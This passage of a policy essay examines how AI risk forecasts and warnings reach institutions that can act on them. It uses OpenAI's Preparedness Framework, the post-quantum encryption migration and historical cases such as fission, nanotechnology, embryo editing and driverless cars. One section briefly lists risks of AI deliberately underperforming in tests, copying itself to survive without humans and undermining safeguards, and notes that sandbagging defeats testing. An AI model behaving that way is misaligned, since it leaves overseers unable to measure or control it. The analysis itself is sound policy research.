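The *International AI Safety Report* has a wider audience and less power. Governments commissioned it after a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, to give policymakers a shared account of the science. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and its advisory panel includes nominees from about 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The report reviews evidence on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how to reduce the risks, but deliberately makes no policy recommendations.

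The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. In between, Bengio's team published two shorter "key updates", explaining that the field was moving too fast for a yearly report to keep up. The October 2025 update covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the November update covered safeguards.

Regular updates like these are a sensible way to handle changing estimates, and the Pentagon's committee, which has to report only once, could copy them. But they only help if someone acts on them, and no government has to reply to a key update, let alone change a law because of it. Their influence on policy depends more on individuals. Bengio, for example, also chaired one of the working groups that wrote the safety chapter of the EU code, so he could bring what he had learned from the report into a document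 with legal consequences.

### OpenAI's "tracked" and "research" categories

Companies can sort risks in a similar way. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides dangerous capabilities into two groups. The "tracked" categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI tests its models for these capabilities and prepares safeguards against them. The "research" categories could also cause severe harm but don't yet meet the conditions for tracking. OpenAI studies how they might lead to harm and how to test for them.

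The 2025 research categories were:

- working autonomously for long periods
- deliberately underperforming in tests
- copying itself and surviving without human help
- undermining safeguards
- helping with nuclear or radiological weapons

OpenAI tracks a capability as its own category only if it meets five conditions. There must be a *plausible* route from the capability to harm. That harm must be *severe*, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The capability must be *measurable*, so that tests can track the danger closely. The harm must be *net new*, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, or as cheaply, with the tools of 2021. It must also be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that people would feel it at once or have no practical way to undo it.

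None of these conditions is a date, so a category can move when researchers find a convincing route to harm or invent a good test, even if their forecast of when the harm will arrive stays the same. This avoids some of the trouble with horizon estimates, but it has the serious weakness that a plausible and severe risk can remain a research category because nobody knows how to measure it. Deliberate underperformance is one example, because a model that is good at hiding its abilities would also be good at spoiling the test. British officials may have the same difficulty measuring loss of control.

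The last condition tends to exclude gradual harms. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks would mostly fail it, since people could in principle correct each small disruption as it happened. OpenAI might reasonably reply that a company's tests are a poor way to track the decline of public trust, but then some other institution has to track it.

OpenAI can move a category fairly easily because the process stays inside one organisation. An internal safety group advises, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. This also means that the people whom stricter safeguards would burden decide whether a risk is serious enough to need them.

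### Who has to answer a warning

An institution that gives a warning usually relies on someone outside it to act, and this is the weak point in most of these arrangements. The AI Act comes closer than most to providing a rule. It created a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then investigate, but doesn't have to. An alert must also concern an identifiable risk from a model, so the panel couldn't send one simply because its members' timelines had shortened.

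Financial supervision has a stronger example in the European Systemic Risk Board, which the EU created in 2010 to watch for dangers to the financial system as a whole. The board can't regulate banks, but it can send a recommendation with a deadline to a government or a supervisor. The recipient must act or explain why it hasn't.

| Warning | Recipient | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's timeline estimate under the EU code | AI Office | Nothing that the code specifies |
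| An alert from the AI Act's scientific panel | European Commission | Nothing, but it may investigate |
| The Pentagon committee's report | Congressional defence committees | Nothing |
| An *International AI Safety Report* update | Governments | Nothing |
| A European Systemic Risk Board recommendation | The government or supervisor it names | Act or explain |

Requiring a supervisor to explain its response to each warning is probably better than requiring it to act on each one. If every warning forced a supervisor to act, foresight staff would in effect be regulating without the proof that regulation normally needs, and they might become reluctant to warn anyone. A supervisor that only has to explain its response can still refuse to act, but it has to give reasons that others can check later. These explanations add work for people who are already short of time, so the rule would have to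 limit how many warnings a body can send.

American legislators have proposed some links of this kind. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have required officials to test advanced systems and then give Congress a plan for permanent oversight, recommending standards and licensing rules based on the test results. This handover would have happened only once and gone no further than Congress, which could have ignored the plan.

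Another proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how far AI systems develop later models on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Federal evaluators could ask companies for internal figures on this, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review. METR saw such data at Anthropic but had to leave much of it out of its published report. A federal evaluator would be better placed to notice that a risk had moved closer, but would still need somebody with the power to respond.

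The SAFE AI Act would avoid much of the problem of passing warnings between agencies by putting the evaluators, the rule-writers and the emergency power in one department. If an evaluator inside a company saw a dangerous capability, the warning would need to reach only the commerce secretary. This is quicker, but it makes one department's judgment decisive. If CAISI underestimated a danger, no other institution would have a clear duty to challenge its assessment. The states could partly fill that role, since the proposal would let them adopt stronger rules.

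There is little direct evidence on whether foresight work changes decisions. In a 2006 evaluation of Britain's national Foresight programme, the University of Manchester's PREST institute concluded that the programme had informed national policies. But a minister may quote a foresight report to support something the government was going to do anyway. To show that the report made a difference, an evaluator would need to know what would have happened without it, and governments rarely leave a record of that.

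The Pentagon's committee offers a chance to look for such an effect, because its legal mandate includes setting measurable goals to guide spending. Its report is due on 31 January 2027, a day before the president's budget request for 2028, which is too late for the report to have much influence on that request, though members could use their findings earlier. The next request is due in February 2028, about five weeks after the committee's legal basis expires.

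## Comparing the arrival date with the time needed to prepare

A distant danger can need work now if preparing for it takes long enough, as Buch's advice to banks on quantum computers implied. If a flood is ten years away, a warning system that takes a year to install can wait nine years, but work on a barrier that takes twelve years to build should have started two years ago. Encryption specialists have been comparing arrival dates with preparation times for more than a decade.

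### Mosca's inequality

Much of the internet's encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a practical amount of time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large and reliable enough quantum computer could solve these problems efficiently, but nobody has built one yet.

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, set out the planning problem in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015). He compared three periods:

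- *x*, the number of years the data must stay secret
- *y*, the number of years needed to change to encryption that resists quantum computers
- *z*, the number of years until a quantum computer can break the present encryption

If *x* + *y* > *z*, it is already too late to protect everything.

The secrecy period matters because a spy can record encrypted data now and read it once a suitable machine exists. This is usually called "harvest now, decrypt later" (House Republican Policy Committee, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect the US government's classified networks, says adversaries are already doing it.

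Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, the hospital needs 8 years to change its systems, and a quantum computer will break the old encryption in 15 years. The first two periods add up to 18 years, so the hospital is starting three years too late. Records it sends during the first five years are safe, because they stop being sensitive before the quantum computer arrives. But the hospital will keep using the old encryption until the eighth year, so a spy who copies records sent between the fifth and eighth years will be able to read them in year 15, while they are still sensitive.

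A shop faces the same machine on the same date as the hospital, and might also need eight years to change its systems. But if it uses encryption only for payment codes that expire within minutes, its *x* is practically zero, so it has seven years to spare.

Equipment can have a similar problem even when it holds no secrets. Before installing new software, many devices check a digital signature that proves it came from the manufacturer. The NSA warns that the signature checks in some hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. For such hardware, the last convenient time to prepare is when the buyer orders it. If a power company buys a device like this in 2027 and keeps it for 20 years, the signature scheme has to withstand every attack developed before 2047.

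### A start date when the arrival is uncertain

Mosca's *z* is a single number, which nobody has for AI. A planner with a probability distribution can instead decide how much risk of being late to accept. If the answer is 10%, the planner finds the date by which the distribution gives a 10% chance of arrival, and subtracts the lead time:

latest safe start = arrival date at the chosen percentile − lead time

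(For data, the planner also subtracts the secrecy period.)

A new law might take five years from first draft to working enforcement, roughly as long as the EU's AI Act took for general-purpose models. Ord's distribution for transformative AI gives a 10% chance of arrival within 3 years, about 20% within 5 and 50% within 12. The table applies the rule to this law and two other kinds of protection, using rough lead times.

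| Protection | Lead time | Latest start, 10% risk of being late | Latest start, 20% risk | Latest start, 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supervisor's order under existing law | 1 year | In 2 years | In 4 years | In 11 years |
| A new law | 5 years | 2 years ago | Now | In 7 years |
| A new field of research | 10 years | 7 years ago | 5 years ago | In 2 years |

If a legislator plans around the median and begins work on a law in seven years, in 2033, the law will have an even chance of coming too late. To keep that chance to 10%, work should have begun two years ago, in 2024. The ten-year figure for a research field comes from Ord's experience. When he first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners.

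Work that has missed its latest safe start can still be worth starting. In his essay for Forethought, Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real impact, and that a book project keeps about 80% of its expected value after allowing for the chance that transformative AI arrives first. Similarly, a law that takes five years to prepare, if begun today, would be ready in time in about four cases out of five. Quicker measures, such as supervision under existing law or an emergency power, would have to cover the remaining case.

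### Assumptions and the cost of acting early

The calculation assumes that the law has to be working when transformative AI arrives, though the harm might come earlier or later. It also assumes that the lead time is known, although legislation is often delayed. If the law took seven years instead of five, the start date for a 10% tolerance would move from two years ago to four years ago.

Another simplification is that the law gives no protection until it is finished and full protection afterwards. In practice, companies may begin to comply while a bill is still in parliament, and a finished law may not work. A law written early may also fit the technology badly. Ord points out that nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. He thinks the leading companies could also be different by 2035, which is a reason to avoid plans that depend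 on the details of the present industry.

A forecaster can't supply the 10% tolerance, because choosing it means weighing the harm of a late law against the benefits of waiting. One way to choose is to look at the effect of waiting another year. Between the fifth and twelfth years, the cumulative probability in Ord's distribution rises from 20% to 50%, or a little over four percentage points a year. Each year that legislators wait therefore adds about four points to the chance that a law needing five years of preparation will be late. Waiting a year is worthwhile only if the benefit is greater than about 4% of the damage that lateness would cause. Hardly any delay can bring that much benefit if the danger is a catastrophe, but legislators could reasonably wait until they understand the problem better if the danger is badly labelled adverts.

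Encryption offers an example of how waiting can prevent wasted work. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme intended to resist quantum computers. The company's Mythos Preview model did the research in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. No production system was at risk, because the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that sets civilian encryption standards, was still evaluating the scheme. A manufacturer that had rushed to put HAWK into millions of devices would have had to replace it.

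An organisation can reduce this cost by starting with work that doesn't require a confident forecast and will be useful whichever scheme is adopted. For instance, it can list everywhere it uses encryption and buy equipment that accepts new algorithms.

### The move to post-quantum encryption

NIST began early, asking cryptographers in 2016 for methods that would withstand quantum computers, an area known as *post-quantum cryptography*. It received 82 proposals, and researchers spent years publicly trying to break them. Several failed, including SIKE, which a team at KU Leuven broke in 2022 in about an hour on an ordinary computer. NIST published its first three finished standards in August 2024.

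Those eight years produced only the standards. Every bank, ministry and hospital then had to find and replace its old encryption, often while relying on suppliers who had not finished their own changes. A 2022 presidential memorandum set 2035 as the target for the US government. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre later set the same year for completing the change and 2031 for moving the most important systems.

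NIST's programme began in 2016, 19 years before the 2035 target. In his 2015 paper, Mosca put the chance that a quantum computer would break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, at 1 in 7 by 2026 and 1 in 2 by 2031. If preparation takes 19 years, it had to start by 2012 to have an even chance of finishing in time, and by 2007 to keep the risk of being late to 1 in 7. Both dates are before the programme began, and protecting data that has to stay secret for years would have required an even earlier start.

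If the US government had sorted risks only by date, it would probably have left this one with a foresight body in 2016, since the most likely arrival date was well over a decade away. It gave the work to a standards agency instead because preparing for it would take so long.

The danger also came closer because researchers found that a smaller quantum computer could break RSA-2048 encryption. In 2012, researchers estimated that this would take about a billion physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2019, Craig Gidney of Google and the Swedish researcher Martin Ekerå cut the estimate to 20 million, with a running time of eight hours. By May 2025, Gidney had a method that needed fewer than a million, though it would run for nearly a week. These reductions came from better algorithms and error correction, so anyone who tracked only the size of real machines would have missed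 them.

A White House executive order of 22 June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, then moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, according to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The order gives large-scale quantum computers as the reason for acting. Traders Union's *U.S. sets post-quantum migration deadlines for federal systems through 2031* reports that agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how computers agree on secret keys in their most valuable systems, and until the end of 2031 to change digital signatures. Google had set its own target of 2029.

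An earlier deadline doesn't reduce the work, so agencies have to hire more people, replace equipment before it wears out, or accept more mistakes.

### The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. This time it did so partly because of quantum computers and partly because AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affected the security of some encryption already in use. The NSA and two other US cyber offices said in a joint statement that these advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies supported the call for faster migration.

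Three days later Anthropic (2026) published another statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, but they moved up their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027.

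NIST had designed its programme around the threat from quantum computers, and so had the White House when it set the 2030 deadline in June. But a mathematical shortcut can make encryption easier to break even if quantum hardware doesn't improve. The attack on HAWK in July had been some warning that AI could find such shortcuts.

A second route to the same harm makes the safe start date earlier. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10% chance of a suitable quantum computer by 2034 and a 10% chance that AI finds a practical attack by then. If the two are independent, the chance that neither happens is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the chance of at least one is 19%. That is nearly double the 10% risk that a planner who considered only quantum computers would have accepted.

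Partly by luck, the migration helps with both dangers, because the new standards rely on different mathematics from the encryption that the companies weakened. But on 30 November Anthropic had published separate research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto reports that the company became "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of both over the long run.

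CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, found no practical danger in the lattice research. The attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. The attack matters because it shows that making lattice systems bigger would add much less protection against quantum computers than people had believed. CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improved versions of the attack soon, but it is unclear whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

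CIRG still recommends continuing the migration, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources. It encourages organisations to combine schemes based on different mathematics and to design systems so that they can quickly replace any one scheme. The NSA also asks for this ability, called *cryptographic agility*. Unlike an early start with a single fixed algorithm, it helps even when the threat is not the one forecasters expected.

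The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026) on the July findings, thinks this could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at finding flaws, because organisations are already replacing their encryption. Schemes that survive testing by AI will deserve more confidence. His optimism depends on AI failing to defeat at least some of the hard problems on which the replacements rely.

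### What the disclosures leave unknown

Anthropic and OpenAI say the discoveries do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The discoveries also don't show that anyone can read ordinary encrypted traffic today, and they provide no evidence that quantum computers will arrive sooner.

Outsiders can't calculate a new *z* either, because they don't know which algorithms are weaker or by how much. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects the guesses that specialists made before the companies' statement. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that common elliptic-curve encryption may be vulnerable to an attack that runs on ordinary computers. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", but noted that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. Rob Joyce,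 formerly of the NSA, called the migration a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency.

The official advice was also uneven. The NSA's instructions mainly covered national security systems, while most organisations follow NIST's standards. NIST (2026) told them on 3 December to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with the systems most at risk, and promised a tighter schedule for retiring the old encryption. But it named no algorithms, and Soghoian thinks NIST's stated confidence in the new standards covered only the published lattice research. A hospital administrator could have learned from this advice that the date had moved, but not by how much.

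Soghoian worries that panic will lead organisations to rush the migration, which would cost more and could take down important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI can cut years from their lead time because they have money and engineers, both of which many hospitals and water companies lack. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wanted organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to work faster, but most users to take a "measured approach" to migration.

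Even a quick migration can protect only what people send afterwards, not data that a spy has already recorded. It can do that only because NIST had finished its first standards two years before the warning. If NIST had started in December 2026 and again needed eight years, organisations would have had no new standard to adopt until late 2034.

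## Four earlier technologies whose expected dates were wrong

NIST began replacing the internet's encryption years before anyone expected a machine that could break it. Governments have often been less prepared for new technologies. The atomic bomb and the first gene-edited children came sooner than most of those responsible expected, and driverless cars came later. Public debate about nanotechnology focused on self-copying machines that nobody could build, while workers were already handling inadequately tested particles.

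### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases energy and neutrons, which can split more nuclei. Physicists soon saw that this chain reaction might be used to make a bomb, but few thought a bomb was close. The letter that Albert Einstein signed for President Roosevelt in August 1939 gave no date for a bomb, and described one that a boat could carry into a port but that might be too heavy for an aircraft.

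The US government was in no hurry either. In March 1939 George Pegram of Columbia University arranged for the physicist Enrico Fermi to brief the Navy. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the only result was that the Navy expressed interest and asked to be kept informed. Roosevelt heard about Einstein's letter on 11 October and replied eight days later that he had set up a committee. He did so because he did not want to risk Hitler being the only one with such bombs, according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information.

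The Advisory Committee on Uranium first met on 21 October 1939, chaired by Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST). In early 1940 the committee recommended funding limited research, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and its first grant was $6,000. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Early Government Support* (2014) notes that the committee lacked a "sense of urgency". It was in effect a foresight body with a small research budget, a defensible choice for a weapon that might need tons of uranium.

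Two refugee physicists in Birmingham changed the estimate. Most of the arguments against a bomb assumed natural uranium, which is 99.3% uranium-238, a form that absorbs many neutrons without splitting. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) instead considered a bomb made of pure uranium-235, the rare form that splits easily, and calculated a critical mass of about 600 grams. In a second part, written for officials, they compared the explosion to 1,000 tons of dynamite and expected the blast to destroy the centre of a big city.

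The critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 is roughly 50 kilograms, about 80 times their figure. Yet *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges the analysis fundamentally sound, and 50 kilograms is still light enough for an aircraft to carry. Officials didn't need an accurate number because their decision depended on whether a bomb required kilograms or tons of uranium.

Britain set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to check whether an atomic bomb could be built. The *MAUD report* records that the members began "with more skepticism than belief". By July 1941 they had concluded that an effective bomb was possible, and they thought the first could be ready by the end of 1943.

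The news travelled slowly inside the American government. According to Mark Oliphant, a physicist on the British committee, Briggs had locked the British papers in his safe without showing them to his own committee. Atomic Archive describes how Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, learned of the findings from a draft his London office sent him in July 1941, days after a disappointing report from American scientists. By 6 November, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) was advising that fission weapons might dominate military action within a few years. Roosevelt approved transferring the work to the Army on 17 June 1942, and General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project that September.

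The handover came 32 months after Briggs's committee first met, 27 months after Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum, and 11 months after the MAUD Committee confirmed their idea.

Secrecy accounts for some of the delay. Britain at first kept Frisch and Peierls, who were legally enemy aliens, off the committee that their memorandum had prompted. According to *S-1 Executive Committee*, the American committee excluded foreign-born scientists for security reasons after a reorganisation in 1940. Those left out included Fermi and Leo Szilard, who knew as much about chain reactions as anyone in the country. Wartime governments had good reasons to keep this research from Germany, but their rules also excluded people who could have judged how urgent it was.

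The later estimates were wrong in the other direction, putting the bomb too early. The first uranium bomb was ready in the summer of 1945, about a year and a half after the MAUD Committee's date. Germany, whose progress had worried Roosevelt, never came close to building one.

Fission is a poor model for most AI policy because Roosevelt wanted the weapon, at least if Germany might get it. The Army took on the project in order to build a bomb, with a huge budget and scientists eager to help. A regulator that takes over an AI risk usually has to restrain companies that would rather continue. The closest equivalent for fission, a civilian commission to control atomic energy, took over in January 1947, about 17 months after the bombing of Hiroshima. The case is better evidence for the narrower point that an advisory committee with little money and no deadline may do nothing with a finding that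 should change everyone's plans.

### Nanotechnology and the particles already in use

Nanotechnology manipulates matter at scales of up to about 100 nanometres, or one ten-thousandth of a millimetre. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler imagined its best-known early danger, "grey goo", in which microscopic machines copy themselves until they have used up the living world. Some campaigners expected that within 20 to 50 years, factories would assemble goods molecule by molecule.

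In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the whole field of nanotechnology. In their July 2004 report, the academies concluded that self-replicating machines were too remote to need regulation. They were more concerned about manufactured nanoparticles that people might breathe in or release into rivers. A substance can behave differently in such small pieces, so safety tests on its ordinary form may not apply. The academies wanted regulators to treat nanoparticles as new chemicals and the government to spend £5 million to £6 million a year for ten years studying their effects.

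The experts had identified the nearer danger by 2004, and ministers largely agreed. In February 2005, the ministers promised to start a research programme immediately and expected substantial progress within two years.

In *Nanosciences and Nanotechnologies* (2007), the Council for Science and Technology, the government's senior scientific advisers, found that Britain had spent £3 million in five years on research into the toxicology and the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials. That is £600,000 a year, about a tenth of what the academies had recommended. Over the same period, one research council was awarding £40 million a year to develop nanotechnology, and the trade department was investing £90 million over six years to help companies sell it.

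Ministers had left the safety work mostly to "responsive mode" funding, in which research councils wait for scientists to propose projects and pay for the best ones. This is sensible for curiosity-driven research but unreliable for filling a particular gap, because scientists may not apply to do routine toxicity tests. A coordination group had listed research priorities but awarded no money. The council wanted a department or agency with the power to allocate funds and start the work.

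The advisers also looked for developments since February 2005 that raised new issues and found none. The estimate of the danger had stayed the same while the response fell behind. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2006) had already criticized Britain for losing its early lead through slow progress.

Definitions also caused trouble. Samsung sold a washing machine that released silver to kill bacteria, and critics worried about the silver's effects on rivers and sewage treatment. Britain's Health and Safety Executive replied that the machine produced silver ions, which are smaller than nanoparticles, so this was not a nanotechnology issue. The reply was scientifically correct but didn't address the critics' concern.

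The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1881* (2018) changed EU chemicals law to require companies, from 1 January 2020, to describe the nanoforms of the substances they register and provide safety data on them. The requirement took effect more than 15 years after the academies' report. Five years later, German authorities found that many registrations still lacked the required data, according to the Federal Environment Ministry's *REACH requirements for nanomaterials in need of revision* (2025). One reason was a shortage of internationally standardised tests suited to nanomaterials, and developing such tests is the kind of work Britain had underfunded.

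Carbon nanotubes took longer still. In 2008 researchers reported that long, stiff ones caused asbestos-like damage in mice. The EU's chemicals agency published its scientific opinion on certain multi-walled tubes in March 2022, and some companies disputed it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/2564* (2024) classifies those tubes as presumed to cause cancer when inhaled. The classification became binding on 1 May 2026, nearly 22 years after the academies' warning.

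The delay has probably done less harm than these dates suggest. In 2007 British producers were making engineered nanomaterials in very small quantities. The council thought that most nanotechnologies posed no new risk to health, though nobody could be sure of that without the tests.

### Nordmann's "if" and "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought the grander visions of nanotechnology were wasting people's attention. His paper *If and Then* (2007) describes a common trick of argument. The writer starts with a remote possibility, for example that *if* nanotechnology could stop ageing, society would have to decide who gets the treatment. The writer then demands action now so that society will be prepared. By this point the writer has dropped the "if", and the reader is worrying about a treatment that may never exist.

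Nordmann makes three objections. The argument depends on credulity, because nobody has shown that the first half is likely. It uses up ethical concern, which he regards as scarce, on "incredible futures" when present developments need it. And the questions it raises are hard to answer sensibly, because people today have no good standpoint for judging humans altered beyond recognition. He would rather ask why anyone should accept a particular promise about the future. He cites nanoparticle toxicity as a problem that people could usefully discuss, because it had already appeared.

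Global warming passes his test for forecasts because the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, and because the warming required no scientific breakthrough.

One of Nordmann's targets is extrapolation. According to the draft minutes of a workshop on links between brains and computers, patients' communication speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later, and might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at that rate. Nordmann doubted that there was such a trend. In 2023 two American teams reported that paralysed people with brain implants had communicated at 62 and 78 words a minute, perhaps half the speed of ordinary conversation. The workshop was some years too optimistic, but closer than he expected. He was right on one point, since the implants decode attempts to speak and can't read thoughts in general.

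He also criticises Bostrom for arguing that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption. Nordmann thought this treated uncertainty as a reason to take a fantasy seriously. Few forecasters would now call Bostrom's remark unreasonable. Nordmann's rule worked well for grey goo but badly for AI, though many sensible people in 2007 probably found the two about equally far-fetched.

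Another philosopher, Rebecca Roache, replied in 2008 that an ethics limited to current or likely problems would leave science without guidance on its direction and would rule out some of the most important ethical work. She considered the issue of speculation a distraction and thought people should concentrate on whatever would do the most good, with a scenario's likelihood being only one part of that judgment. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify preparing for an unlikely event if the damage would be bad enough.

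Roache's test requires estimates of probability and damage, which were what people lacked for both grey goo and nanoparticles.

The British spending figures are also relevant to Nordmann's fear of distraction, which resembles the later complaint about distant AI risks. Toxicology did lose out, but to the development and sale of nanotechnology. The council's review doesn't mention any programme on self-replicating machines that took the money. Speculation may have occupied philosophers and newspapers without taking much funding from toxicology.

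### Embryo editing, 2015 to 2026

In 2012 researchers showed that CRISPR, a system bacteria use against viruses, could cut DNA at a chosen point, which made gene editing much cheaper and easier. An edit to an adult's blood cells ends with that patient, but an edit to an embryo can pass to later generations. In April 2015 a team in Guangzhou reported the first editing of human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed into babies.

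That December the American, British and Chinese academies brought scientists together in Washington. In their statement, the organisers called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. They treated this use as a future prospect but gave no date. They also didn't say who would decide when each condition had been met, and the statement had no legal force.

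The US National Academies went a little further in February 2017. Their committee thought clinical trials might one day be permissible for serious inherited diseases, if families had no reasonable alternative and oversight was strict. It wanted much more research first. Many people saw this as a change from ruling trials out to postponing them.

On 25 November 2018, news broke that twin girls had already been born from embryos edited by He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that HIV uses to infect cells. Three days later, he defended the work at the second international summit, in Hong Kong. His work met none of the American committee's main conditions, since the girls had no inherited disease and their parents had safer ways to avoid passing on HIV.

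The scientists had been estimating when embryo editing would be safe and acceptable, and had paid less attention to when somebody would try it anyway. That could happen much sooner, because CRISPR was cheap, fertility clinics already knew how to transfer embryos, and the first person to succeed could expect to be famous. The scientists were right about the safety problem, but somebody went ahead before it was solved.

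A better forecast would have helped only if somebody had the power to act on it. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited pregnancies from gene-edited embryos but carried no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, an offence not specific to gene editing. An amendment to China's criminal law then made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. The amendment took effect on 1 March 2021, 27 months after He's announcement.

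Secrecy mattered at least as much. Chinese investigators found that He had forged his ethics approval and avoided supervision. But he had also confided in several American scientists, and at least one, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, knew of the pregnancy months before the public. Some objected privately, though none had an obvious authority to report him to. In 2021, a World Health Organization committee recommended creating a confidential way to report such work.

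American law was stricter than the academies' advice. Since December 2015, Congress has used yearly spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that involves a deliberately modified embryo. The ban applies whether or not the science is ready, but it expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

In May 2025, three organisations in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Later that year, an American start-up called Preventive announced about $30 million in funding to study whether embryo editing could be made safe, and at least one other company had similar plans. Going into 2026, China had a specific criminal offence, the United States had a ban that needed yearly renewal, and investors were paying for research that might satisfy the first of the 2015 conditions.

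The proposed moratorium replaces those conditions with a date. A date is easier to enforce because everyone can tell when ten years have passed, but the moratorium could expire while the technique is still dangerous.

### Driverless cars, 2017 to 2026

Governments expected driverless cars too soon. In November 2017 the British government said it wanted self-driving cars with no human operator on the roads by 2021. In 2018 the European Commission expected cars to handle some motorway driving on their own by 2020. Ford had promised a car without a steering wheel for taxi services by 2021. Officials relied heavily on companies for these dates, and the companies needed to impress investors.

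The first driverless taxis arrived roughly on time. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. Wide use took far longer, because a car that handles nearly every ordinary journey can still fail at roadworks or when a police officer waves it aside.

The US House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017. It would have let each manufacturer eventually sell up to 100,000 cars a year that didn't meet standards written for human drivers, compared with 2,500 under existing law. It would also have stopped states from setting their own rules for the vehicles' design and performance. A Senate version left committee that October but never reached a floor vote. Some Democrats thought its safety rules were too weak and wanted to protect injured people's right to sue. In March 2018 an Uber test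 car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona, which made compromise harder. Both bills lapsed in January 2019.

Britain started the slow work of legislating for driverless cars early because it optimistically expected them by 2021. Its law commissions began a review in 2018 and finished in 2022, and Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. That would have been six years late if driverless cars had filled British roads in 2021, but the technology was delayed too, which gave legislators time to catch up.

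California had acted even earlier, with a 2012 law that told the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write rules for driverless cars. Companies need DMV permits to test or run these cars, so the DMV could act without a new law. In October 2023 it suspended the permits of Cruise, a Waymo competitor, about three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026). On 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). A widely shared video also showed a Waymo trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's DMV barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them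 "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

The restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The order covers only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

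In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The restriction could still be reasonable, because one particular fault can put road workers in serious danger even if the cars are safer on average. The DMV could deal with that fault while leaving the city service running.

### Which failures came from the estimate

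| Case | Early expectation | First institution | Event that changed it | Time to transfer or response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
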